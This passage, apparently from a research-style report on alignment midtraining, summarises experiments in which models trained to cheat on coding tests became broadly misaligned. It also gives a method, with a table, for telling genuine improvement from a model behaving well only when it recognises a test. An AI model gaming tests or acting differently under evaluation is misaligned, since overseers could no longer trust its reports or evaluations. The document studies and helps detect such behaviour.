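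The copies ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but differed less on questions from a textbook. In chat tests, the copies trained on either set of documents generally behaved as well as or better than the third copy. In agent tests, all three had similar average scores. Because even the documents about bad behaviour sometimes helped, the researchers suggested that the documents may simply have made alignment more prominent to the model. They also warned that such training might make models better at recognizing tests instead of better aligned.

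*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives a clearer example of an improvement that looked real until later training. A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can start to misbehave in unrelated situations too. Other researchers had prevented this wider misbehavior by telling the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable there. Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described such cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws.

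The documents seemed to work at first, because the model described cheating favourably, applied this view to related questions, defended it in debates, and approved of its own cheating. The researchers then trained the model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating. The documents made the resulting misalignment worse, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without documents or any other protection. Prompts that called cheating acceptable still prevented the misalignment.

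A second experiment helps explain the difference from Li and colleagues' results. Jose and Stastny wrote documents claiming that models that cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents judged actions this way more often. The documents could create a new association, as in the cheese example, but they did not override the link between cheating and bad behaviour that the model had presumably learned in pretraining. This explanation is tentative because Jose and Stastny used one model and one training environment, and a larger or more specific set of documents might have worked.

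*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether the effects of midtraining last through later training. Reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios has given more encouraging results. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used it to reward beneficial traits. The improvements extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

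### Comparing near and far inputs

Developers can distinguish narrow learning from evaluation awareness by testing four groups of inputs before and after training. Near inputs are of kinds included in the training data, and far inputs are of kinds held out from it. Near and far inputs are each split into a group with signs of a test, such as implausible tool results, and a group without them. In the table, "better" means that the failure rate clearly fell.

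| Near, with test cues | Near, without cues | Far, with test cues | Far, without cues | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Better | Better | The improvement extends to the new kinds tested |
| Better | Better | Same | Same | The model learned the training kinds only, and needs broader data or better reasons |
| Better | Same | Better | Same | The model behaves well when it recognizes a test |
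| Better | Same | Same | Same | The model learned superficial features of the synthesized scenarios |
| Better | Better | Better | Same | The improvement reaches new kinds only when the model recognizes a test |

Small tests can easily produce the wrong pattern by chance. Developers need about 600 inputs in each group, both before and after training, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 2%.

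The versions with and without cues should differ only in those cues. Changing the environment while keeping the task, as the UK researchers did, is safer than rewriting the request, because rewriting may change the right answer. If the model can tell from the task itself that it is being tested, developers can suppress its internal signs of that awareness and compare the result with the effect of suppressing random patterns.

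Researchers also need to repeat the whole comparison after any further training. Jose and Stastny's model would have looked successful if they had tested only its answers about cheating.

Far inputs without cues are the hardest group to build. Real transcripts are the best starting point, but as Anthropic notes, some high-stakes situations may have none.
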